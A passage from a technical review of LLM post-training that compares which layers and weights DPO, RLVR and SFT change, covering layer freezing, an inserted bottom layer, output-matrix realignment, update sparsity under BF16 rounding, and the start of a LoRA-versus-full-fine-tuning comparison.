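| Top three | 4.05% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| Bottom layer | 14.94% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| Bottom three | 16.38% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All layers | 20.16% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training only the bottom layer gave 69% of the gain from full DPO, and training only the top layer gave 6%. The pattern was the same for the smaller model, which scored 9.49% with only the bottom layer trained, 3.52% with only the top layer trained and 11.44% with full DPO.

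Training only the top layers also lowered both models' MT-Bench scores below their SFT baselines, so these layers did learn something from DPO, but it made the models worse at conversation.

### An extra layer in front of a frozen model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang then froze every original layer and inserted a copy of the first layer in front of it. They set the copy's attention output matrix and MLP down projection to zero, so at first the copy added nothing to the residual stream and the model behaved exactly as before. They used DPO to train only this new layer, which makes up about 2% of the 8-billion-parameter model's parameters.

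With the inserted layer, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.45% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.16% for full DPO. The inserted layer also did slightly better than full DPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen2.5 models. So preference tuning can work without changing any of the original weights, if the frozen layers receive a different input.

The other benchmarks were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.4% with the inserted layer and 26.2% with full DPO. Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 after SFT to 6.70 with the inserted layer, but rose to 7.80 with full DPO. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the drop to the single-turn training data, but full DPO raised the score using the same data, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics also dropped, from 82.2% to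 72.7%, although Llama's rose from 57.0% to 60.7%.

Since the original weights are untouched, skipping the new layer gives back the SFT model. Zhu, Zhang and Wang run both versions and blend their scores for the next token, which lets a user choose how strongly the preference tuning applies. Halving the new layer's weight in the blend lowered the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 24.4% to 14.0%, and doubling it raised the score to 34.3%.

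### The learning rate in each condition

In these comparisons, the runs that trained only top or bottom layers all used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Full DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with the same $\beta$, and the inserted layer used that lower rate with $\beta = 0.005$. Zhu, Zhang and Wang picked the best settings from a search for full DPO and the inserted layer, but ran the layer-freezing experiment at a single setting. At that setting the inserted layer scored 17.66%, which is closer to the 14.94% from training the original bottom layer.

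A follow-up study shows how much the settings matter. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with four methods at two learning rates and two values of $\beta$. The SFT model started at 5.42% on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), and DPO took it to these scores:

| Method | $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $\beta = 0.01$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.01$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $\beta = 0.005$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.005$ |
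|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bottom layer | 17.53% | 20.66% | 25.74% | 19.94% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4.33% | 22.04% | 5.31% | 17.99% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 6.29% | 21.50% | 7.12% | 24.97% |
| Full DPO | 25.20% | 12.05% | 26.94% | 6.09% |

The ranking reverses with the learning rate. Full DPO did best at the lower rate, where LoRA barely changed the model, and worst at the higher rate. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Both studies report 25.20% as the full DPO result for this model, but full DPO reached 26.94% at the settings that suited the inserted layer, slightly above the inserted layer's best score.

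The layer-freezing result needs the same caution. Training the bottom layer beat training the top layer by 11 points, but changing only the learning rate changed full DPO's score by 13 points at one value of $\beta$ and 21 at the other. The rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ may have been too high for the top layers, which would also explain the lower MT-Bench scores. The experiment shows that training the bottom layer can produce most of the gain, but it's weaker evidence that training the top layer can't.

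### Middle layers under a fixed budget

Chen, Dong and Zhang (*Hierarchical Alignment*, 2025) got the best results by training layers in the middle of the network. They applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each run, they trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of one block of neighbouring layers, nine of Qwen's 28 or eleven of Llama's 32. They covered the depth of each model with eight overlapping blocks and trained each block with three random seeds.

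They ranked the blocks by DPO loss on held-out comparisons. With adapters on Qwen's first nine layers, the loss was 0.692, barely below the starting value of 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing. The loss was lowest for layers 13 to 21 (counting from zero), at 0.675, and rose for later blocks. Llama's loss was lowest for layers 6 to 16, at 0.656, and above 0.681 for the two deepest blocks.

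The next comparison kept the number of trained parameters exactly equal. One version had rank-16 adapters on the middle third of the layers, and the other had adapters of rank 5 or 6 on all layers. The middle-third version had lower loss on both models, by 0.009 on Qwen and 0.006 on Llama.

A lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. On Llama, both language-model judges preferred the version with adapters spread over all layers, even though its loss was higher. They also preferred rank-16 adapters on every layer, which have about three times as many trained parameters, to the block that the search had selected. On Qwen, neither the judges nor a panel of three people found a clear difference between the selected block and all layers. The panel compared Chinese translations of the answers to 120 prompts per model, and the translation may have hidden some differences in style.

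All of these runs changed the models only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.675 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 between the two log ratios in the DPO formula, if the gap is the same for every pair. Training would then have multiplied the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by only about 1.4. The experiment may therefore show which layers learn fastest under these settings, and longer training could produce a different order.

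Xue and Mirzasoleiman also got their best results from middle layers when they taught a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. They connect this to earlier findings that the directions responsible for safety behaviour are most prominent in a model's intermediate activations. But the GPT-J experiments on editing facts showed that the layers where information is visible need not be the best ones to change.

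### Learning which updates to keep

Depth is only one way to divide up a network. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, scored each weight matrix separately. They use "layer" for a single matrix, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 transformer layers of seven matrices each, has 224 of them. Their method, ILA, works in five steps:

1. Train the model by SFT, with LoRA or full fine-tuning, until the loss hardly changes from one step to the next. Each matrix $W_i$ now has an update $\Delta W_i$.
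2. Give each update a switch $\gamma_i$, so that the model computes with $W_i + \gamma_i \Delta W_i$. At 1 the switch keeps the update, and at 0 it restores the original matrix.
3. Define the important matrices as those whose switches are on in the setting with the lowest loss, given a limit on how many can be on.
4. Because there are $2^{224}$ possible settings, replace each switch with $\sigma(s_i)$, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can then adjust the scores $s_i$ while the updates stay fixed.
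5. Rank the matrices by score. Shi and colleagues count the top 75% as important.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with three instruction datasets that differ greatly in size and content. For the same model, the important matrices overlapped by nearly 90% between datasets. They differed between the two models, so a ranking found for one model may not hold for another.

The 90% overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because two random selections of 75% of the matrices would share 75% of their members on average. Comparing the matrices left out is a stricter test. If two selections of 168 matrices have 90% in common, they share about 151, so the two groups of 56 left-out matrices share about 39, or 70%, compared with 25% by chance. The matrices that matter least are therefore similar across datasets, though not as similar as the 90% figure suggests.

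ILA scores matrices that were trained together, so an update can look unimportant because updates to other matrices have the same effect. Shi and colleagues therefore trained models with some of the matrices frozen from the start. Freezing the least important quarter improved performance, and training only the most important 10 to 30% did about as well as training all of them. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, training only the MLP matrices scored 3.41 on MT-Bench, close to the 3.45 from training everything, while training only the attention matrices scored 3.31.

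It may not matter much which quarter of the matrices is frozen to get the benefit. Chen, Dong and Zhang mention LISA, a method that freezes most layers at random during training and can match or beat full fine-tuning. Freezing may help simply because it limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values. ILA concerns SFT, so its rankings might not carry over to preference tuning.

### Training only the output matrix

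A developer can also freeze every layer and train only the output projection, the matrix that scores possible next tokens, which is at the opposite end of the model from the inserted bottom layer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly adjusts how it presents them.

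Two studies from 2023 prompted much of the interest in this idea. According to Shi and colleagues, the LIMA study produced a high-quality assistant by SFT on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, and Lin and colleagues found that alignment mostly changes stylistic words such as transitions. Lin and colleagues also introduced URIAL, which improves a base model's answers without training by placing a few example responses in the prompt. Both studies show that simple methods can work well, but neither measures how much of alignment is superficial.

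To measure it, Chen, Perin and colleagues paired a base model with its aligned version and gave both the same text. They added a trainable update $\Delta W$ to the base model's output matrix and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t^{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, P_t^{\text{base}+\Delta W}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. The update therefore learns to reproduce the aligned model's probabilities for each next token, using only what the frozen layers already compute. The study counts any behaviour the update can reproduce as superficial.

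Each table cell gives three percentages, one each for the base model, the base model with the new output matrix, and the aligned model. An answer counts as harmful if a GPT judge gave it the worst rating on a five-point scale.

| Model | Harmful answers | Correct on school mathematics | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 / 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
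| Mistral 7B | 92 / 12 / 6 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 29 / 0 / 0 | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

The new output matrix gave nearly all of the safety gain and eliminated toxic answers in all four models. It gave 67% to 94% of the gain in truthfulness, but only 25% to 62% of the gain in mathematics. The hypothesis therefore holds best for refusing openly harmful requests, avoiding toxic text and structuring an answer, and does not extend to the improvement in reasoning.

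One example shows a limit of changing the output matrix, which improved the structure of the model's answer but could not fix its addition. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new output matrix, it wrote out the steps and found the right cost of each item, \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave their sum as \$894. The aligned model gave the correct total of \$694.

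Base and aligned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the new output matrix removed almost all of the difference there. More of the difference remained in later tokens. This would explain why refusals were easy to reproduce, because the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. The frozen layers then process those words as part of the text and produce a continuation consistent with them.

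These safety results are limited because the 100 harmful test questions came from the same benchmark as the harmful training questions, and the tests did not include jailbreaks. SFT on the small LIMA set of good examples did not make Llama 2 7B safe. The model gave harmful answers to 84% of the questions, more than the base model, whereas the URIAL prompt reduced the rate to 7%. The new output matrix had an advantage over both because it was trained on an aligned model's responses to similar questions.

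"Superficial" here describes where the change was made; it doesn't mean that refusing requires no understanding. The output matrix can make refusals more likely for harmful requests but not harmless ones only if the final vector already differs between the two. The frozen layers of the base model must therefore have computed that difference before alignment training.

Results from a variant of the method suggest that the learned correction is fairly general. This variant takes the base model's scores for the most likely next tokens as input and learns to adjust them, so models with the same vocabulary can share a correction. A correction learned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's rate of harmful answers from 80% to zero and raised its mathematics accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%. When Chen, Perin and colleagues attached a correction to an aligned model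 that had stopped refusing harmful requests after further fine-tuning, its rate of harmful answers fell from 96% to 8%.

### Why the results point to different layers

Training the output matrix may have worked better than DPO on the top layers because the two experiments used different training signals. The output matrix was trained to match an aligned model's probabilities for every possible next token. DPO uses only pairs of responses, and its loss can fall even when both become less likely. A top layer might therefore be able to produce much of the aligned behaviour even if DPO fails to train it to do so. The experiments also measured different things. One tested whether the model refused harmful requests, which depends on a few opening words, while the other used AlpacaEval 2, which judges whole answers.

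The number of frozen layers above the trained one matters too. Suppose training changes the output of layer $k$ by a small vector $\delta_k$. In a model with $L$ layers, the change that reaches the output matrix is approximately

$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{k+1})\,\delta_k,$$

where the matrix $J_j$ describes how a small change in the input of layer $j$ alters what that layer adds to the stream. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the change that passes straight through. If $k$ is the top layer, there are no factors and the change goes directly to the output matrix. If $k$ is the bottom layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 31 frozen layers process the change, so a small adjustment can alter what all of them compute. GopherCite falls between these cases, since its 32 trained layers could build on one another. Its improvement therefore doesn't contradict the poor results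 from training one or three top layers.

The bottom layers' longer path to the output gives them more influence, but it may also make them harder to train. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* measured how much of the remaining error each layer could correct, across four models and seven datasets. Earlier layers could often correct more of it but were harder to optimise, because their inputs vary far more along some directions than others. A learning rate that suits the directions with large variation is then too low for those with little. If this also holds for preference tuning, training the bottom layers could work best under some settings and achieve almost nothing under others.

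The two DPO studies fit this account. Chen, Dong and Zhang used $\beta = 0.1$, and their bottom block learned almost nothing. With the bottom layer that Zhu, Zhang and Wang inserted, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.08% on AlpacaEval 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 17.66% at $\beta = 0.01$, with the same learning rate. The value of $\beta$ could therefore explain part of the disagreement.

The studies also differ in the weights they trained and the models they started from. Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained every matrix in the bottom layer without a rank limit. Chen, Dong and Zhang trained only low-rank attention adapters, with 3.2 million parameters on Qwen and 4.7 million on Llama, and froze the MLP matrices, which seem to matter more in SFT. Zhu, Zhang and Wang started from models that had just been through SFT on dialogues, while Chen, Dong and Zhang applied DPO to the models as released.

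On this evidence, no particular layer has to be trained. Training only the bottom layer, an inserted layer, a middle block or the output matrix can produce a large part of some aligned behaviour. It is still unclear which of these works best for preference tuning, because neither DPO study tuned the learning rate separately for each position.

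## When nothing is frozen, which weights change?

Even in full fine-tuning, many weights can end up where they started, and update sparsity measures how many. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, and the model has $n$ of them, it is

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. A sparsity of 80% means that one weight in five changed. It doesn't tell us how far those weights moved, and the unchanged weights still take part in every calculation.

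### Unchanged weights in released models

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to released models whose developers had used full fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if its BF16 values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Preference tuning or RLVR left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of RLVR.

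The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly all matrices changed to a similar degree. Only the small normalisation parameters stayed almost entirely unchanged. On average, the weight updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

Such a high rank is not very surprising. If 20% of the entries in a 4096 by 4096 matrix change at scattered positions, each row has about 820 changed entries, and the rows are very unlikely to be linear combinations of one another. A few directions can still account for most of a high-rank update.

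Mukherjee and colleagues think updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar responses, without earlier SFT on similar text, left only 6.8% of weights unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another, so the DPO loss does not by itself make updates sparse. Some of these comparisons use released models, which may also differ in learning rate and length of training.

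### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether a model can be trained without updating the weights that end up unchanged. They fully fine-tuned a model and noted which weights differed at the end. Next, they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but zeroed the gradients of the unchanged weights at each step. They ran this test with DPO on Tulu 3 and with PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. PRIME is a form of RLVR that also rewards individual reasoning steps.

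The retrained models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones. The average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9% for DPO, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained model, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 72.2% for PRIME, compared with 69.8%. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94% of the weights matched those of the fully trained model for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them matched.

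Most of these matches were guaranteed, because a weight that did not change in the full run and had no gradient in the second run has the same value in both models. If the DPO run was about as sparse as the released Tulu model, such weights account for 81 of the 94 percentage points, and about two thirds of the weights that did train also matched.

The looser tolerance, 0.0001, is very large for these runs. Both used a learning rate of 0.0000005, so a weight would need roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. For a weight of 0.01, the tolerance is also wider than the gap between neighbouring BF16 values.

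The test scores are better evidence, because they show that freezing most of the weights did no measurable harm. But no run trained a random set of weights of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that these particular weights were necessary. A developer also can't use the method to avoid full training, since finding the set requires a full run first.

### Changes that BF16 cannot store

Merging a LoRA adapter can lose small changes because BF16 (bfloat16) has gaps between neighbouring values, which are wider for larger numbers. These gaps can also distort a count of unchanged weights.

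- Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If training tries to add 0.00001 to a stored weight, the nearest available value is still the old one, and the change is lost.
- Near 0.001, neighbouring values are about 0.0000076 apart. A weight can move to the next value, which is a real change in the file, and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured five models and found that the median weight magnitude ranged from 0.010 to 0.018, while about 5% of weights had magnitudes below 0.001. Small weights change most easily because the gaps between representable numbers are narrower near zero.

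Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged only if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring BF16 values always differ by more than that, so the test effectively checks whether the stored bits are identical. By this measure, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

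The choice of test can considerably change the result for the same model. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, has a sparsity of 53.8% in the relative test, but *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.4% using the fixed tolerance.

An appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues shows the same problem in preference-tuned models. The table gives the share of weights counted as unchanged under their usual tolerance and under a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is nearly an exact comparison. KTO and SimPO are preference-tuning methods related to DPO, and PPO is an older policy gradient method.

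| Model | Method | Tolerance 0.00001 | Tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B (base, then SFT) | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

With the stricter test, sparsity ranges from 50% to 88% across all the preference-tuned models in the appendix. The contrast with SFT remains, but it is smaller than the original range suggests.

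### Learning rate, precision and optimiser

Even an exact count of changed weights depends on the size of the training steps. Most developers train with Adam, an update rule that rescales each weight's gradient so that a typical step is about the size of the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of RLVR, but about 99% of the stored BF16 values did not change between steps.

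They explain this by comparing the size of a step with the gap between BF16 values. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.000003 per step but has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, which takes around 13 steps in the same direction. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the trainer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can add up. If the trainer keeps only BF16 weights, any step too small to change the stored value is lost.

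Finer number formats reveal more changes. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), fewer than 1% of a 30-billion-parameter model's BF16 weights changed between successive updates of the copy that generates responses. In FP16, which has smaller gaps between values, 2.4% changed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the same training in 32-bit precision produced models with identical performance and no update sparsity. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate instead, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

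The difference between SFT and RLVR may therefore come largely from the size and consistency of the steps. RLVR tends to use lower learning rates because large steps make it unstable. Its steps are also less consistent in direction. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It was 0.997 in SFT and about zero in RLVR. Steps in unrelated directions partly cancel, so fewer weights move far enough for their stored value to change.

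The same study shows that models can reach similar accuracy while changing very different numbers of weights. Qwen3 models were trained with RLVR using either a version of Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Adam changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD changed 0.01%, but the average score on six benchmarks was 69.5% with Adam and 70.0% with SGD. Both counts of changed weights are probably too low because they use the fixed tolerance. Still, a gap this large suggests that most of Adam's changes aren't needed to reach this accuracy.

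Rounding affects preference tuning too. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, looked for the best learning rate $\eta$ when only the last $k$ layers train. With 32-bit weights, each step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to $\eta k$, so the best rate falls as $1/k$. With weights stored only in BF16, a lower learning rate makes each change smaller, and fewer changes survive rounding. The loss reduction is then proportional to $\eta^2 k$, and the best rate falls only as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Experiments with SFT, DPO and RLVR matched both rules.

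These rules also apply to Zhu, Zhang and Wang's comparison of top and bottom layers. With 32-bit weights, the best learning rate should be 32 times lower for training all 32 layers than for training one. With BF16 alone, it should be about 6 times lower. They used a rate ten times lower for full DPO than for single layers, which is between these two predictions. Their rate for the top layer may therefore have been closer to fair than the tenfold difference suggests.

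### Sparse, low-rank and small updates

A sparse update changes few weights, a low-rank update acts along few directions, and a small update moves the weights only a short distance. Three tiny weight updates show that an update can have any one of these properties without the others:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{sparse}}\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{low-rank}}\qquad
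\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.002&0.001&0.001\\0.001&0.002&0.001\\0.001&0.001&0.002\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{small}}$$

The sparse update changes three of the nine weights but has full rank (3). The low-rank update changes all nine but has rank 1. The small update also changes all nine and has rank 3, but its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 0.004, compared with 1.7 for the sparse update and 3 for the low-rank one.

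Rounding can make a small update look sparse. Suppose training changes the diagonal weights of a 3×3 matrix by 0.002 and the others by 0.001. If all nine weights lie between 0.5 and 1, where BF16 values are about 0.0039 apart, the 0.001 changes are less than half the gap and disappear, while the 0.002 changes are just over half and round up to the full gap. The saved update is then 0.0039 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which is sparse but has full rank.

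The data suggest that preference tuning leaves most stored weights unchanged, at least when the training text is close to what the model already writes. Many of the changes also seem to be small. In the KTO model, 28.2% of the weights changed, but 86% of those moved by no more than 0.00001. In Tulu 3 8B, only 22% of the changed weights moved that little.

The evidence doesn't show that full preference tuning produces low-rank updates. The DPO and KTO updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had nearly full rank, but the researchers did not report the stable rank, which would show whether a few directions dominate. Evidence for a dominant low-rank part comes only from RLVR, where the rank-1 part of an update recovers most of the reasoning gain. RLVR updates were also more concentrated with SGD than with Adam, taking less than a third as many directions to cover 99% of their squared size.

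The 32-bit experiment also used reinforcement learning. Rounding probably hides many changes in DPO too, but finding out how many would require directly comparing DPO in BF16 and 32-bit precision.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues argue that sparsity is a side effect of a bias in where training changes the weights. They compared five RLVR models that different developers trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and methods. In one middle layer, they divided the number of weights that training had changed in both models of a pair by the number it had changed in at least one. The average was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random positions.

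The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix. In a separate run, the same rows and columns stood out at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, even as the number of changed weights grew. Zhu and colleagues explain this pattern with three "gates".

1. In RLVR, a model learns from its own responses, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly. Let $K$ be the largest KL divergence that a step causes, and let $\mu$ measure how strongly the outputs respond to the weights in the least sensitive direction of the update. For small steps, the update $\Delta$ then has a length of at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$.
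2. The structure of the pretrained matrices determines where a step of limited size goes. Changes along the directions with the largest singular values, called principal directions, would disturb the outputs most, so training favours other directions.
3. BF16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

The mathematics for the second gate shows that a small update can rotate the principal directions only slightly. If $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$th singular value and the next, the space of the top $k$ directions rotates by an angle whose sine is at most $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2/\gamma_k$, where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the update's largest singular value. This bound holds for any small update, including one from SFT, so the claim that RLVR steers updates away from principal directions depends on experiments instead.

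The released models are consistent with this account. RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the principal directions less than SFT did, even in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. But a smaller update in any direction would produce the same result.

Zhu and colleagues also marked the principal weights, which are the largest entries of a weight matrix when it is rebuilt from its top singular directions. RLVR changed these less often than expected by chance and changed low-magnitude weights more often. Rounding could explain both results, because large weights need larger steps before their stored values change. When the team excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, but rounding would have that effect too.

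To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, they rotated the value and output matrices of some layers in a way that left the model's function unchanged. They also shuffled the attention heads in one layer. After RLVR, the positions of the changes in these layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. The pattern therefore depends on the values in the pretrained matrices. But rotating a matrix also alters which entries are large, and shuffling moves the entries to new positions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the second gate from that of rounding.

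The account is also less complete for preference tuning. The argument for the first gate depends on the model learning from its own samples, but DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of responses. Zhu and colleagues still found stable singular values and few changes to principal weights in one DPO model and one SimPO model, though low learning rates alone might explain that.

### Freezing weights by position and direction

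A more direct test is to freeze chosen weights and see whether RLVR still works. Zhu and colleagues did this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using only the pretrained matrices to choose which weights to train. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights in the linear layers | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
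| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal half gave the lowest score at both measurements. Training the non-principal half did as well as training a random set with nearly 1.5 times as many weights. These differences support the claim that some weights are more useful to train than others, though they are only a few points. The 74% set also came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps, and a developer can choose it without first doing a full run.

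Zhu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. If the useful changes barely affect the principal directions, a small adapter may be able to approximate those changes while the frozen weights preserve the main structure.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapter from a matrix's principal directions. *LoRA Without Regret* had suggested that such variants might improve on ordinary LoRA. The team compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on the 1.5-billion-parameter model at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and at three learning rates, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 64. PiSSA gave no clear gain, and its training often collapsed early at higher learning rates.

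The learning rate may be a simpler cause of the collapse. The same rate can change the product $BA$ much more under PiSSA than under ordinary LoRA, because LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, while both of PiSSA's matrices start with large values.

TinyLoRA improved Qwen's math performance with updates confined to each matrix's top two principal directions, which is evidence against a strict reading of the account. RLVR can evidently learn through principal directions when restricted to them, even if unrestricted training mostly changes weights elsewhere.

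### What separate runs have in common

Wu and colleagues looked at whether RLVR models trained separately from the same starting point change in similar ways. Most of the changes were in the transformer layers and were spread almost evenly across depth, as in the earlier study. RLVR rarely changed the token embeddings or the output matrix. SFT changed the output matrix substantially, which Wu and colleagues connect to SFT's use of fixed target tokens. Neither pattern shows which parts have to be trained, since training the output matrix alone can reproduce much of a model's refusal behaviour.

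Separate runs often change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. When they compared a DPO model with a PRIME model trained on different data, the weights changed in both made up 59% of one model's changes and 33% of the other's, compared with 23% and 13% by chance.

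Yet updates from different runs can point in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RLVR models, one pair with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. Within each pair, the two models' updates were almost orthogonal in every layer (their cosine similarity was close to zero). Wu and colleagues conclude that each run finds a different shortcut.

Their counts for the 7-billion-parameter pair show how both findings can hold. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other 23.3%, and 11.5% changed in both. So 81% of the weights changed in the sparser run also changed in the other, compared with the 23% expected by chance. But the two runs moved 49% of these shared weights in opposite directions, about the 50% expected by chance.

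This doesn't hold for every pair. In a mathematics model and a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, the updates had opposite signs in only 10% of the shared weights. The same team developed both models and may have reused data or an earlier version, which could explain the agreement.

Shared positions are also weaker evidence for a special set of weights than they seem, because the chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. In any run, changes show up more easily in small weights, so a fairer baseline would compare weights of similar magnitude.

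The disagreement in direction can cause problems when developers merge models. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of the 7-billion-parameter pair, which scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a mathematics benchmark. The merged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model that both started from. Averaging two SFT models produced a score of 71.9%, slightly higher than the better of the two. Some of the loss may come from answer format, because these tests depend on extracting the final answer from the text. The coding model, for instance, scored 57.3% on this benchmark but only 4.8% on easier school problems.

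Wu and colleagues compared only RLVR and SFT models. Separate DPO runs change many of the same weights, but it is unknown whether the runs move those weights in the same direction.

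## Do LoRA and full fine-tuning produce the same model?

Similar scores don't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning have produced the same model, because even two runs of the same method can reach similar scores with updates that point in unrelated directions. Comparing the weights isn't enough either. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, point out that different weight updates can give similar predictions, while a small difference in weights can cause a large difference in output. Part of an adapter's rank can go to directions that are large in the weights but hardly affect the model's predictions. A comparison therefore also has to cover how the two models behave outside the task they were trained on.

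### The 2024 comparison on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics. They used either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction tuning, a form of SFT, on 73 or 103 million tokens of questions and answers. In each case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to all seven matrices of every layer, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

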